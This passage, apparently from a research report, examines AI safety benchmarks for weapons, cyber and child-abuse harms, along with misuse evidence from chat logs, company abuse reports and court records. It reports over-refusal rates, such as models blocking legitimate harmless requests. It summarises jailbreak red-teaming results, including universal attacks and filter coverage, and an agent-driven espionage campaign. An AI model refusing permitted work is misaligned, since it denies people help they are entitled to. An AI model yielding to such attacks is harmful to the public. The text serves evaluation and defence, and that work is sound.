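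A model may partly replace specialist knowledge for people who are already scientists. Anthropic paired biologists with experts in using language models and asked them to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outscored all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, instead of 16 hours, but no team worked without AI to test this. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the teams with a specialist scored slightly higher than those without.

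Trials of novices are therefore poor evidence about trained people, who start closer to success and are better at spotting a model's mistakes. These trials also can't rule out rare but dangerous cases. If one novice in 200 could succeed only with a model, a trial with 77 people in the model group would have about a 68% chance of including no such person.

### Is the information already online?

People often object to concern about harmful answers on the grounds that a motivated person could find the same information with a search engine. This is true for many items, and refusing those protects the developer's reputation more than the public. Hadley replies in CTC Sentinel that an old manual on the internet is different from a model that recreates it, adds to it, and keeps coaching and encouraging the reader. His reply combines several claims, some better supported than others.

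The claim that models help by gathering information has fairly good support. In one of Zhang and colleagues' eight benchmarks, everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. It was the only benchmark on which novices with models did no better than those without (53.4% compared with 58.2%). The researchers suspect this was because participants no longer had to find the literature, which is where the models would have helped. Other problems with the benchmark make it a weak test, but the explanation is plausible.

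Models can also correct mistakes, which a search engine rarely does because it doesn't have access to the user's work. Zhang and colleagues estimated that access to a model increased the share of responses with a major correction by 37 percentage points, with an interval from about 6 to 67. They suggest that correcting mistakes contributed more to the improvement than providing explanations did, although only 12% of participants rated error detection as the most useful kind of help. But the laboratory transcripts show that models also introduce serious mistakes. A model provides this kind of uplift only if it fixes more mistakes than it introduces, which newer models seem more likely to do.

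The evidence on coaching is thinnest. Hadley argues that small nudges can add up over a long conversation, for example by removing a person's doubts about an attack. That seems plausible for someone who is isolated and undecided. But his pilot used single questions, and the biology trials recruited willing participants to do harmless or hypothetical work, so none of these studies tested whether a model makes a person more likely to attack.

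The objection is strongest for items with a short, complete answer that is easy to find and easy to recognize as correct. StrongREJECT's one-hour rule selects for such items, and many stock examples are also of this kind. The objection also applies when the attacker already has the information they need, as with most requests about knives.

Hadley's reply fits items that require someone to combine scattered sources, adapt a plan to their own circumstances, or work out why an attempt failed. The pilot's requests about planning and operational security are probably in this group, since the general advice is public but applying it to a particular situation takes work. HarmBench's contextual items also fit this description better than its standard ones. For fraud and propaganda, the uplift may come from volume instead. Few people could write ten thousand different deceptive messages in an afternoon,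 and comparing a single message with a web search would miss the advantage a model gives them.

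## How the tests cover weapons, cyberattack and child abuse

Requests that would give an attacker real help with a biological weapon are among the most important to include in a safety test, but designers can't simply publish them in a public dataset. Tests on chemical and nuclear weapons have similar problems, as do tests on cyberattacks to a lesser degree. For child sexual abuse material, the law may prevent testing altogether. Designers have partial workarounds, and each one affects what the score means.

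### Why the gravest harms are hard to test in public

Even an unanswered question can be an information hazard, because a precise one may show a reader which method is worth trying. The grading material is usually more hazardous, because a judge that checks for useful content needs a description of what a useful answer contains, and for a weapons request that description is already part of the answer. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested how well the safeguards of leading models hold up under attack. For each of their 360 requests, they collected answers from a model whose safeguards no longer worked and turned the key information into a grading rubric. Publishing those rubrics would give readers a summary of the model's most useful answers.

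Designers who want to release their test items therefore tend to stay within what is already public. *SOSBench* (Jiang, Ma et al., 2026) uses only unclassified, open sources, and *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande et al., 2025) also uses only unclassified information. This restriction is milder than StrongREJECT's one-hour rule, because public information can still take an expert to find and understand. But these tests can't show whether a model would reveal or work out something that isn't public.

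The restriction matters most for nuclear weapons, where governments classify much of the important knowledge. A test designer needs a security clearance to check whether a detailed answer is right, but then can't publish the item. Tests also tend to put nuclear and radiological threats in one category, although spreading radioactive material is very different from building a nuclear bomb. In the more technical half of the test by Timm and colleagues, that category has 36 requests divided equally among six subjects, and only six requests concern nuclear weapon systems.

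Experts who can write good items are scarce, and their time is expensive. BioTIER, a test of biology refusals described in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, took 15 PhD-level specialists and three rounds of review to produce 542 requests. Knight and colleagues employed experienced red teamers but concede that they lack the specialized knowledge of actual malicious actors. Timm and colleagues had one language model write the first drafts and others rate them. The raters had to be open-weight models because proprietary ones often refused to rate the drafts.

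Two specialists rated each of the technical requests in that test, and in chemistry and explosives they partly disagreed about which requests were viable and harmful. The materials and methods involved also have ordinary uses in industry and teaching. When specialists disagree about whether a request is dangerous, a model's answer to it is weak evidence of a safety failure.

There are many public test items for cyberattacks, including the 13 sets of malicious-code requests that Young and Moody reviewed. But attack is hard to separate from defense, since a security tester and a criminal may want the same program. Knight and colleagues cited this problem, along with the lack of an objective threshold for automated grading, when they left offensive cyber operations out of FORTRESS. Timm and colleagues did include 72 cyber requests, and their automated judge missed 11.4% of the successful attacks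 in this domain, compared with 33% in biology. However, the correct labels came from red teamers, who probably knew more about hacking than about pathogens.

### Child abuse material and UK law

A tester who sends a text request for child abuse material runs little legal risk if the model refuses, but can commit a crime if it complies. The risk is therefore greatest with the models that most need testing. UK law prohibits making or possessing abuse images, including AI-generated ones. It also prohibits possessing any item that contains advice on sexually abusing children, which could include a chatbot's written answer.

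Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, acknowledged in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that the law blocked companies from testing whether a model could produce child abuse material, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they tried. As a result, developers could not identify when their safeguards failed.

People already use AI to make child abuse videos. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, according to a UK government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The factsheet gives this as an increase of 26,385%, which implies 13 videos the year before.

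The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) reported that the act described in the factsheet became law on 29 April 2026. The act lets the Secretary of State create a legal defense for authorized testers. Hanson explained that the defense could cover child abuse material, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, and that it could apply to text, such as advice on grooming, as well as images. A government announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities like the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

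However, the act doesn't authorize anyone by itself. Ministers must first make regulations, and Parliament must approve them. In the House of Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the government promised strict safeguards and said that breaking the conditions might become a criminal offense. In May 2026, the factsheet still described the defense as a power to permit testing. It is unclear whether ministers have made the regulations since, and a UK developer can't rely on the defense until they do.

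Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes another part of the act, which creates a new offense of developing or offering a chatbot that generates certain prohibited content. A developer could therefore face prosecution for an output it had no clearly lawful way to test for.

Public tests of high-consequence domains mostly leave out child abuse. FORTRESS, SOSBench and the AI Security Leaderboard have no category for it, and StrongREJECT deliberately keeps details of it out of its test items. AILuminate covers the sexual exploitation of children, but its official test set is confidential. A buyer who looks only at public "severe risk" scores will therefore learn almost nothing about one of the few severe harms that people already commit with AI on a large scale.

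### Testing knowledge instead of refusals

WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test avoid publishing dangerous requests by using harmless questions that only a model with dangerous knowledge would be likely to answer correctly.

These tests can detect rapid changes in ability. Knight and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, reached the 94th percentile among expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, while a November 2024 version of GPT-4o reached the 53rd. Such a jump makes it much more important that models refuse harmful virology requests, but the test doesn't measure whether they do.

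As Jiang and colleagues point out, WMDP can't directly test refusals because its questions are harmless, and a well-behaved model should answer them.

*10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, from an outside monitoring project, shows that a model's knowledge of chemistry is a poor proxy for its willingness to share it. Leading models scored similarly on WMDP's chemistry questions but refused SOSBench's chemistry requests at very different rates. About 30% of the models refused more than 80% of the requests, while 25% refused fewer than 40%.

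Knowledge tests are still useful for deciding where refusals matter. A model that knows almost no virology can't help an attacker much in that field, even if it answers every question. If a model outscores most virologists, failing to refuse even a few percent of harmful requests is serious. But when a company's filters are on, a low score could mean that they blocked the questions, so testers have to run the model without filters to measure what it knows.

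### Requests built from hazard regulations

SOSBench does test refusals, using requests that take some scientific knowledge to understand. Its 3,000 items are divided equally among chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. Experts first collected the names of hazardous things from official regulations and standards. For chemistry, they used a fire-safety standard and kept only substances with the highest rating for both flammability and instability. Jiang and colleagues added technical synonyms and inserted all these terms into request templates.

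Some of the templates were new and drew on real incidents, but others came from AdvBench, which Jiang and colleagues searched for words such as "bomb". A test that was supposed to go beyond the old stock examples therefore still contains some of them. A language model then rewrote the requests to make them more varied. Three small models answered the rewritten requests, and Jiang and colleagues excluded terms that never drew a harmful answer from any of the three.

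This is the reverse of StrongREJECT's screen, which kept requests that models refused. A substantial failure rate is therefore partly built into SOSBench, at least for models that resemble the three small ones. The differences between models are more informative. Of four 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 gave answers that violated the benchmark's policy to 84.9% of the requests, GPT-4.1 to 50.3%, GPT-5 to 20.4% and a version of Claude 4 Sonnet to 10.6%. The paper's conclusion gives 79.1% for DeepSeek-R1, apparently from an earlier version.

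GPT-4.1's result is striking because Jiang and colleagues say the model can score as low as zero on AdvBench. The two tests used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain a 50-point gap. A model that reliably refuses familiar requests can evidently fail to refuse many that are more technical.

GPT-4.1's failure rate was 85.0% in pharmacology but only 31.4% in chemistry and 37.4% in biology, so the results don't show that it helped with half of all weapons requests. Without pharmacology, its average would have been 43.3%. The mix of harms is also surprising for a test of hazardous science. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the items and found that 26% concerned unlicensed advice and high-risk decisions, while only 4% concerned violence and terrorism. The largest group, illicit behavior, made up 41% and may also include some weapons requests.

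Taking terms from regulations ensures that each item mentions something officially hazardous, but not that the request is severe. The name of a controlled drug could appear in a request for dosing advice or for help with a mass poisoning. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a future version score answers by the hazard level in the regulation, which would account for how hazardous the substance is but not for what the person plans to do with it.

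### Harmful requests with harmless twins

FORTRESS, from the data company Scale AI, pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic. Of the 500 harmful requests in its public part, 180 concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, 132 concern political violence and terrorism, and 188 concern financial and other crime. Red teamers wrote the requests to be hard for current models to refuse, so the benchmark tests models under attack conditions. For each harmful request, they also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions to check whether the reply contains specific help beyond what is easily available elsewhere.

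A panel of three language models answers the rubric's yes-or-no questions, and the risk score is the average share answered yes. A reply with one useful detail therefore scores lower than a complete plan. This improves on a simple pass or fail, but the rubric's writers had to judge what was easily available, and nobody tested whether the answers would work.

The harmless twins showed how often each model refused legitimate requests, which the risk score alone would have missed. In the 2025 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14.1 out of 100, but refused 21.8% of the harmless requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 1.4% of them and had a risk score of 66.3. OpenAI's o1 had a risk score of 21.7 and refused 5.2%, so Claude's extra caution brought a fairly small reduction in risk while blocking many more legitimate requests.

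The harmless twins are less useful when a company's filter blocks requests before they reach the model. On the current leaderboard for Scale AI's *Fortress*, a blocked harmful request gets a harm score of zero, but a blocked harmless request doesn't count as a refusal. A filter that blocked everything would get perfect scores on both measures. Leading companies now rely heavily on such filters, so the over-refusal scores may make some of their products look more useful than they are.

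The number of public requests about individual threats is small. Only 30 concern biological weapons, compared with 65 on explosives and 67 on fraud. Even if those 30 resemble what a capable attacker would want, a model that refused them all could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

### Questions that a chemist and an attacker might both ask

Designers often leave out ambiguous requests. FAR.AI, the research organization behind the AI Security Leaderboard, created an earlier dataset called *ClearHarm* partly because many requests in existing datasets were ones a developer could reasonably allow, such as requests for medical advice. Leaving out ambiguous requests makes failures easier to interpret, but attackers have no reason to avoid questions that also have innocent uses.

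All 600 questions in DualChem, written by chemistry experts, are ambiguous in this way, since the same answer could support legitimate research or harm (Sehwag 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). Scale AI developed the benchmark under a research agreement with a center at NIST, the US standards agency, and government specialists influenced its scope and its list of question types. Their involvement is valuable because they may know which steps in making a weapon are difficult, but it doesn't mean that the questions contain government secrets or that the government endorses a particular score.

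More than 30 models averaged about 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%. Access to a model raised the accuracy of people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry from about 32% to 48%. The models often identified questions as dual-use but answered most of them anyway, and identifying a risk was only weakly related to refusing.

This could be the right behavior, though Sehwag presents it as a weakness in the safeguards. If most of the people who ask a question are students and working chemists, a model should often identify the risk and still answer. So there is no obviously correct refusal rate on DualChem. It is more worrying that the models' danger ratings for the scenarios agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings. Whatever policy a company chooses for ambiguous questions, a model can't apply it well if it can't identify the dangerous ones.

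BioTIER handles the ambiguity by making the right answer depend on who is asking. It has 249 requests that a model should always refuse, 149 that it should refuse for the general public but answer for verified researchers, and 144 that it should always answer. This makes it clear whether a refusal is correct, at least if one accepts SecureBio's boundaries.

The 52 models refused anywhere from under 10% to almost 100% of requests in the first two groups. The best open-weight model refused less than half. Nearly all the models answered nearly all of the harmless requests, and cautious models' mistakes were mostly near the boundary. SecureBio concludes that a model can become safer without refusing much more ordinary biology. That seems right for these requests, though 144 items can't represent everything biologists ask.

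### Technical requests and openly malicious ones

A request can be dangerous because it has a harmful purpose or because it asks for technical information with few harmless uses. Timm and colleagues test these separately. Their Propensity set has 180 requests with an obvious harmful purpose, and their DeepHarm set has 180 technically specific requests that don't state a purpose. Both sets have 36 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

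The openly malicious requests test whether a model refuses when the user makes the danger plain. A model could pass by reacting to words that signal bad intent, like the "triggering cues" that Golchin and Wetter found throughout AdvBench. To refuse the technical requests, the model or its filters have to recognize the danger from the content itself. To make this a fair test, Timm and colleagues tried to exclude requests that would be harmless without the stated purpose.

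They first sent each request ten times without any attack, and counted a failure if any reply gave harmful help. The table shows how many requests each model failed on.

| Model | Openly malicious requests (of 180) | Technical requests (of 180) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 15 |

All four models would have looked identical if the test had included only the openly malicious requests. The technical requests showed that Grok 4.5 would answer about 8% of requests for dangerous information if someone kept asking, including seven of the 36 on radiological and nuclear subjects. Yet when Timm and colleagues asked Grok to label the 180 technical requests, it either labeled them harmful or blocked them in all but one case. As with DualChem, recognizing a risk did not always lead to a refusal.

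A model can also fail in the opposite way, by answering a crude request but lacking the knowledge for a technical one, which is one reason to keep both sets. In the main experiment, an attack counted as "universal" only if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in a domain. An attack that worked on every request in one set but fewer than half in the other would not qualify. Of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. None were universal against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

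Testing the domains separately also showed where companies had put their filters. Gemini's outer filter blocked 97% of the technical biology requests and none of the cyber, explosives or radiological and nuclear ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's blocked about 81% in both biology and cyber but only 6% in explosives. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 blocked every request in every domain, so the model's perfect score doesn't show what it would have done without them.

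Timm and colleagues chose technical requests that were unmistakably misuse, rather than the most damaging ones an attacker could make, partly because extreme scenarios may be easier for safeguards to detect. They didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate or how much those answers would help an attacker. Their results are therefore good evidence of which safeguards are weak, but they don't show how much damage would result.

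### Secret items and outside scrutiny

Keeping test items private stops attackers from learning from them and developers from training on them, whether by accident or to improve a score. Gray Swan, an AI security company, keeps the items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private to prevent such training. The tracker's chemical and biological tests each cover 54 models and measure how often an attack succeeds in getting help with a weapon. Three of the November 2026 results appear below, alongside the same models' risk scores on FORTRESS.

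| Model | Gray Swan, chemical | Gray Swan, biological | FORTRESS risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 13.4 ± 1.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 16.0 ± 1.5 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 14.2 ± 1.9 |

Gray Swan's figures are the chance of success in a single attempt. If attempts were independent, someone attacking GPT-6.2 Astra on biology would have a 50% chance of success after about 24 attempts, and someone attacking Gemini 4 Neon after about 11. In practice, a company might suspend the account first, or an attacker might keep repeating an approach that never works.

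The tests rank these models differently. On Gray Swan's chemical test, Gemini 4 Neon failed about four times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra and more than twice as often as GPT-6.2 Sol. On FORTRESS, Gemini had a slightly lower risk score than Sol, but the margins of error for all three models overlap. The tests use different scoring methods and attacks, and FORTRESS also includes fraud and political violence. To check whether the choice of requests explains the different rankings, an outsider could read 500 of FORTRESS's items but none of Gray Swan's.

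Researchers discovered AdvBench's repetition and mistakes because anyone could download the dataset. A private test may have the same defects, and nobody outside the organization would know. Commercial testers have good reasons to be careful, including their reputations, but the same incentives didn't prevent the defects in AdvBench, which academics published.

Private test items don't stay fully private when an evaluator tests a closed model, because the evaluator has to send them to the developer's servers. The evaluator then depends on the developer not to save them for training.

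Keeping test questions secret is clearly the better choice for the most dangerous technical requests. A flawed score can mislead buyers and regulators, but a good weapons question with a detailed answer key could help someone build the weapon. The case for secrecy is much weaker for requests about fraud or harassment, because publishing them gives away little. The main reason to keep those secret is contamination, where models train on the test questions, and a designer can deal with that by holding back only some of them.

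Scale AI has published 500 of the more than 1,010 harmful requests in FORTRESS and keeps the rest private. Outsiders can use the leaderboard, which covers both parts, to roughly compare a model's results on the two. DeepSeek-R1 had a risk score of 78.1 on the public requests and has 74.4 on the leaderboard. If the leaderboard score is a simple average over all the requests, R1 scored about 71 on the private ones. Other models from the original paper, including o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also have lower risk scores on the leaderboard than on the public requests, usually by one to five points.

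Contamination would normally produce the opposite pattern, with models doing better on the requests they had seen. The private requests may be easier or cover a different mix of subjects. Scale AI could settle the question by publishing separate scores for the public and private requests. Separate scores would also reveal future contamination, because a newer model trained on the public requests would improve more on those than on the private ones.

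Another compromise is to describe the categories without publishing the dangerous requests. Timm and colleagues list 30 subjects for their technical requests and give the number of items in each. Readers can see that nuclear weapon systems have six items and that chemical weapons have the same weight as hazardous solvents, but they can't tell whether the six nuclear items are versions of one question.

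Some designers give selected people more access. FAR.AI offers its unredacted report to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers, and SecureBio gives BioTIER to developers and verified biosecurity researchers on request. Developers can use this access to fix weaknesses, but their own models are being tested. Once they have the items, a higher score may only show that they fixed their models' responses to those particular requests. BioTIER scores have already shifted within about three months, with refusals by Gemini 3.1 Pro rising by almost 30% after Google added a filter and refusals by GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 falling.

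An independent auditor would be a better check, especially one with the security clearance to assess nuclear or weapons-related items. The auditor could run a similarity check like Golchin and Wetter's on the private set. Without revealing any items, the auditor could then report how many distinct requests the set contains, how often experts disagreed about them, and what share would meaningfully help a trained person if answered.

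## What people actually ask for and do with AI

Reading a benchmark's requests can show whether they are dangerous, but not whether anyone makes them. Evidence of what people ask for and do with AI comes from chat logs that researchers have published, AI companies' reports on accounts they banned, and incidents that reached the police, the courts or the press. These records cover different people, so a kind of misuse can dominate one and be missing from another.

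### Public chat logs

To study what people ask AI for, researchers mostly use two public collections of chatbot conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from 2023, held on free websites where people could try out and compare chatbots. WildChat gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to have their conversations published. Some researchers weight benchmark scores by how often each kind of request appears in WildChat.

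Unlike most benchmark items, these requests came from people using a chatbot for their own purposes. But the users had been told that others might read their conversations, so anyone planning a serious crime had good reason to go elsewhere. Other people visit such sites to provoke the model and see what it says, so a shocking request may only be a test. WildChat's standard version also leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, which are kept in a separate, restricted version.

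*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough comparison between a benchmark and a chat log. To study how 16 models word their refusals, the team used 200 harmful requests, 132 from the benchmark SORRY-Bench and 68 from the chat log LMSYS-Chat-1M. They sorted all the candidate requests into 14 categories using Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that labels unsafe text.

The log supplied 19,829 candidate requests, heavily concentrated in hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation. Those three categories make up 46 of the 68 log requests in the final set. None of the 68 are about indiscriminate weapons, elections, nonviolent crimes, intellectual property or specialized advice.

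This indicates what people type into a public chatbot but does not estimate prevalence. Li, Wang and colleagues first chose ten requests per category, using the log only where SORRY-Bench had too few, which added eight log requests. The other 60 came from the log alone, but no category could exceed 25 requests in the final set. Child sexual exploitation and sexual content both reached that cap, so their share of the log pool may well be larger than their share of the sample.

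The counts of zero are even less reliable. Even if the 60 requests had been a simple random sample, finding none about weapons would be compatible with a true share of nearly 5%, or almost a thousand of the 19,829.

A bigger problem is that requests entered the pool only if both Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged them. The OpenAI labels date from the log's release in 2023, when the tool had categories for hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but none for fraud, weapons or elections. It would probably have missed a calmly worded request about any of those. The subjects missing from the log sample are therefore largely the ones the filter wasn't designed to detect.

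The pool also included only English conversations with a single user message, which excludes anyone who approached a harmful subject gradually. Llama Guard's judgment is uncertain. It did not class 87 of SORRY-Bench's 440 items as unsafe, although the benchmark's designers chose them all as requests that a model might be expected to refuse.

The log is much better evidence for the harms it contains. Sexual requests involving children were common enough to reach the cap. On average, the 16 models refused about 77% of those in the final set, compared with about 95% of requests about violent crimes. These figures exclude requests that a provider's filter blocked. Some of the requests may be mislabeled, but a subject that is common in the log and refused less reliably than violent crimes deserves more attention than public tests of severe risks give it.

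### Developers' abuse reports

A company's abuse report can include only the cases the company notices. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company finds cases through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. Misuse that none of these four catches goes unreported, and so does most misuse of models that people download and run themselves.

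One company may also see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an influence campaign that Anthropic had exposed to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had banned the year before. Adding the two companies' cases together would therefore count that actor twice.

Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. It devotes about 40 pages to influence operations, 37 to cyber operations, 30 to surveillance and four to scams and fraud. These page counts are a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is, because investigators have less to say about another case of a familiar crime such as a romance scam.

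The report's seven harm areas omit child sexual exploitation, hate and self-harm, although all three appear in the chat logs. One of the seven is distillation, in which a rival copies Claude by training on its answers. Like the bans on building competing models that Klyman found in usage policies, this category concerns damage to the company as well as any danger to the public.

A larger and more systematic dataset covers cyber misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, comparing summaries of each account's activity with a standard catalog of attack techniques. The sample includes only banned accounts with enough detail to classify, so it probably favors people who used the model heavily.

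About two-thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malware, so the 13 sets of malicious-code requests reviewed by Young and Moody reflect something people do ask for. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move through a network after breaking in, but their average risk score was 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Anthropic devised the score, which combines the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact.

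The most dangerous case, an espionage campaign that Guru and colleagues gave the maximum score of 100, would be hard to recognize from its individual techniques. It used 30, and several low-risk accounts used more. The campaign stood out because the attackers had connected the model to other software so that it could carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. A benchmark made of separate requests can test whether a model writes a malicious program, but not whether it will run a whole operation.

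The 2023 chat logs couldn't have captured this activity either. Of the 832 accounts, 80% misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which didn't exist when LMSYS-Chat-1M was collected.

Google also investigates break-ins, and because these investigations start with a victim, they can uncover attacks in which the attacker used another company's model. The May edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on work by Mandiant, its incident-response business, on misuse of its Gemini models, and on its own research. The November edition covers both Gemini and non-Google tools, and the accompanying announcement, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), describes a shift toward autonomous attacks.

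That agrees with Anthropic's account. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second, though they note that better detection may have contributed. Both companies have a stake in the subject, and Google's announcement also promotes its own AI security product. But the trend is plausible, since general-purpose agents got much better over the same period.

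Abuse reports can also lag behind the newest models. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models. For cyberattacks, it credits the models' safeguards. Another possible reason is that both models came out partway through the reporting period, which left less time for anyone to misuse them or for Anthropic to find out.

### Operations built from harmless requests

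Many of the requests in these reports would look innocent on their own. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men through a fake dating service. The scammers asked ChatGPT to translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, analyze their accounts and help with their website. In isolated cases people were more open about what they did, including one who gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

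The table lists ordinary requests from four operations alongside more revealing ones. The two influence campaigns come from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), which Antoniuk (2026) summarizes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

| Operation | Requests an honest user might make | Requests that give more away |
|---|---|---|
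| Romance scam | Translate messages, analyze accounts, update a website | Pressure a victim to make larger payments |
| Fake law firms that "recover" scam losses | Translate messages, write a reply in a lawyer's style | Make a fake bar association card |
| Russian campaign in Latin America | Write reports for superiors | Create fake leaked documents |
| Iranian campaign | Improve articles, write pitches to editors | Write batches of political comments for social media |

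OpenAI doesn't publish counts for each kind of request, but ordinary requests seem to have been a large part of the total. Translation was the most common use in the law-firm scam. The Russian accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write reports about their work, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

Some requests mattered more than others that look worse. The Iranian operators' social media comments drew few likes, views or replies. But the operators also used seven fake journalist identities to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The articles probably reached more people than the comments did, but a benchmark designer would be much more likely to write an item about mass-producing comments than one about polishing an article.

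The Russian campaign set up a supposed research center and hired people in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Much of what the center published was the hires' own research rather than AI output. Some of the operators' false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. In August, OpenAI had exposed a similar campaign, in which Russian accounts promoted a self-described community of experts (OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026)).

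OpenAI concluded that the October operations closely resembled complex influence operations from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier, which suggests modest uplift. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question, so evidence that people misuse a model for propaganda does not yet show that the propaganda works.

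The ordinary requests would make poor benchmark items, because a model could pass only by refusing to translate a message or edit an article, which would be over-refusal in nearly every other case. A company can recognize the fraud from an account's activity as a whole, because few honest users translate love letters, track how much each recipient could pay and invent fees to collect from them. To test for this, an evaluator would need to use long sequences of requests and measure whether the company's monitoring catches the account, not just whether the model refuses.

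Even an appropriate refusal may not stop an operation. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but it refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. A harmful-request benchmark would count the refusal as a success and would probably not include the editing request.

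### Incidents and court records

Incident records start from the harm. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, for example, and its editors add those supported by published reports, mostly news stories. The evidence is therefore easy to check, but a case is recorded only if the harm is visible and someone knows that AI was involved. The victim of a romance scam usually can't tell whether a chatbot translated the messages. Frauds are therefore likely to be missing even when the losses are large, while a single unusual attack can receive worldwide coverage.

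Police and prosecutors can sometimes find out what a suspect asked an AI by searching the suspect's devices. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said that a soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel had used ChatGPT to look for information about explosives. That June, US prosecutors said in a criminal complaint that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs had researched explosives with an AI chat program.

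These cases partly justify the stock examples. Violent people do ask chatbots about explosives, though the bomb requests in AdvBench may be repetitive. It is less clear that the answers affected what these people did. OpenAI said that in the Las Vegas case, ChatGPT gave information that was already public online and warned against illegal activity.

Company abuse reports contain little about individuals like these. Anthropic devotes 18 pages to conventional weapons, but The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes those pages as being about weapons software. Investigators who look for organized groups could easily miss one person who asks a few questions before an attack.

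Courts also see harms that involve no attacker. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped their son plan his suicide. OpenAI has denied responsibility. The allegations in a lawsuit are unproven until a court rules on them, but a lawsuit can reveal whole conversations that researchers wouldn't otherwise see. A threat-intelligence team wouldn't look for a case like this one because the person at risk was the user.

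Outside records can confirm parts of the companies' accounts. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm issued public alerts about the fake recovery service that OpenAI described, and the FBI warned that the scam targeted vulnerable people, especially the elderly. The alerts are good evidence that the scam was real, but they don't show how much money the victims lost, which OpenAI knows mainly from what the scammers typed, or how much worse ChatGPT made the scam.

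Anthropic says a Russian espionage operation that used Claude targeted more than 20 organizations. Microsoft had published its own report in July 2026 on how the group reached victims through hotel networks. That report supports Anthropic's description of the attack, but only Anthropic could see how the group used Claude.

The best count of AI-generated child abuse material comes from groups that search for the material itself, such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The videos it finds are direct evidence of harm, so no one has to infer the harm from requests. But it's usually impossible to tell from a video which model made it or whether that model's developer had tried to prevent this. Many of the videos were presumably made with downloaded models, and those would never appear in a company's abuse report.

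### The same harms in four records

The table compares these records with the benchmarks described earlier. The page counts come from Anthropic's September 2026 report, and the log figures come from the sample by Li, Wang and colleagues. None of the columns measures prevalence.

| Harm | Benchmarks | Log requests, of 68 | Abuse reports | Incidents and court records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Overrepresented in ten older datasets | 0 for all nonviolent crimes | Several OpenAI cases; 4 pages | FBI alert about one of the same scams |
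| Cyber intrusion | At least 13 sets of malicious-code requests | 2 on misuse of code tools | 832 accounts; 37 pages | Break-ins investigated by Google; Microsoft's hotel report |
| Influence operations | Elections missing from MLCommons' first test, added later | 0 on elections | OpenAI's August and October cases; 40 pages | Fact-checks and official denials |
| Hate | 1,000 items in AILuminate | 14 | Not one of Anthropic's seven areas | Single messages rarely reach the news |
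| Child sexual exploitation | Missing from most public severe-risk tests; confidential items in AILuminate | 17 | Not one of the seven areas | 3,443 AI-generated videos found in 2025 |
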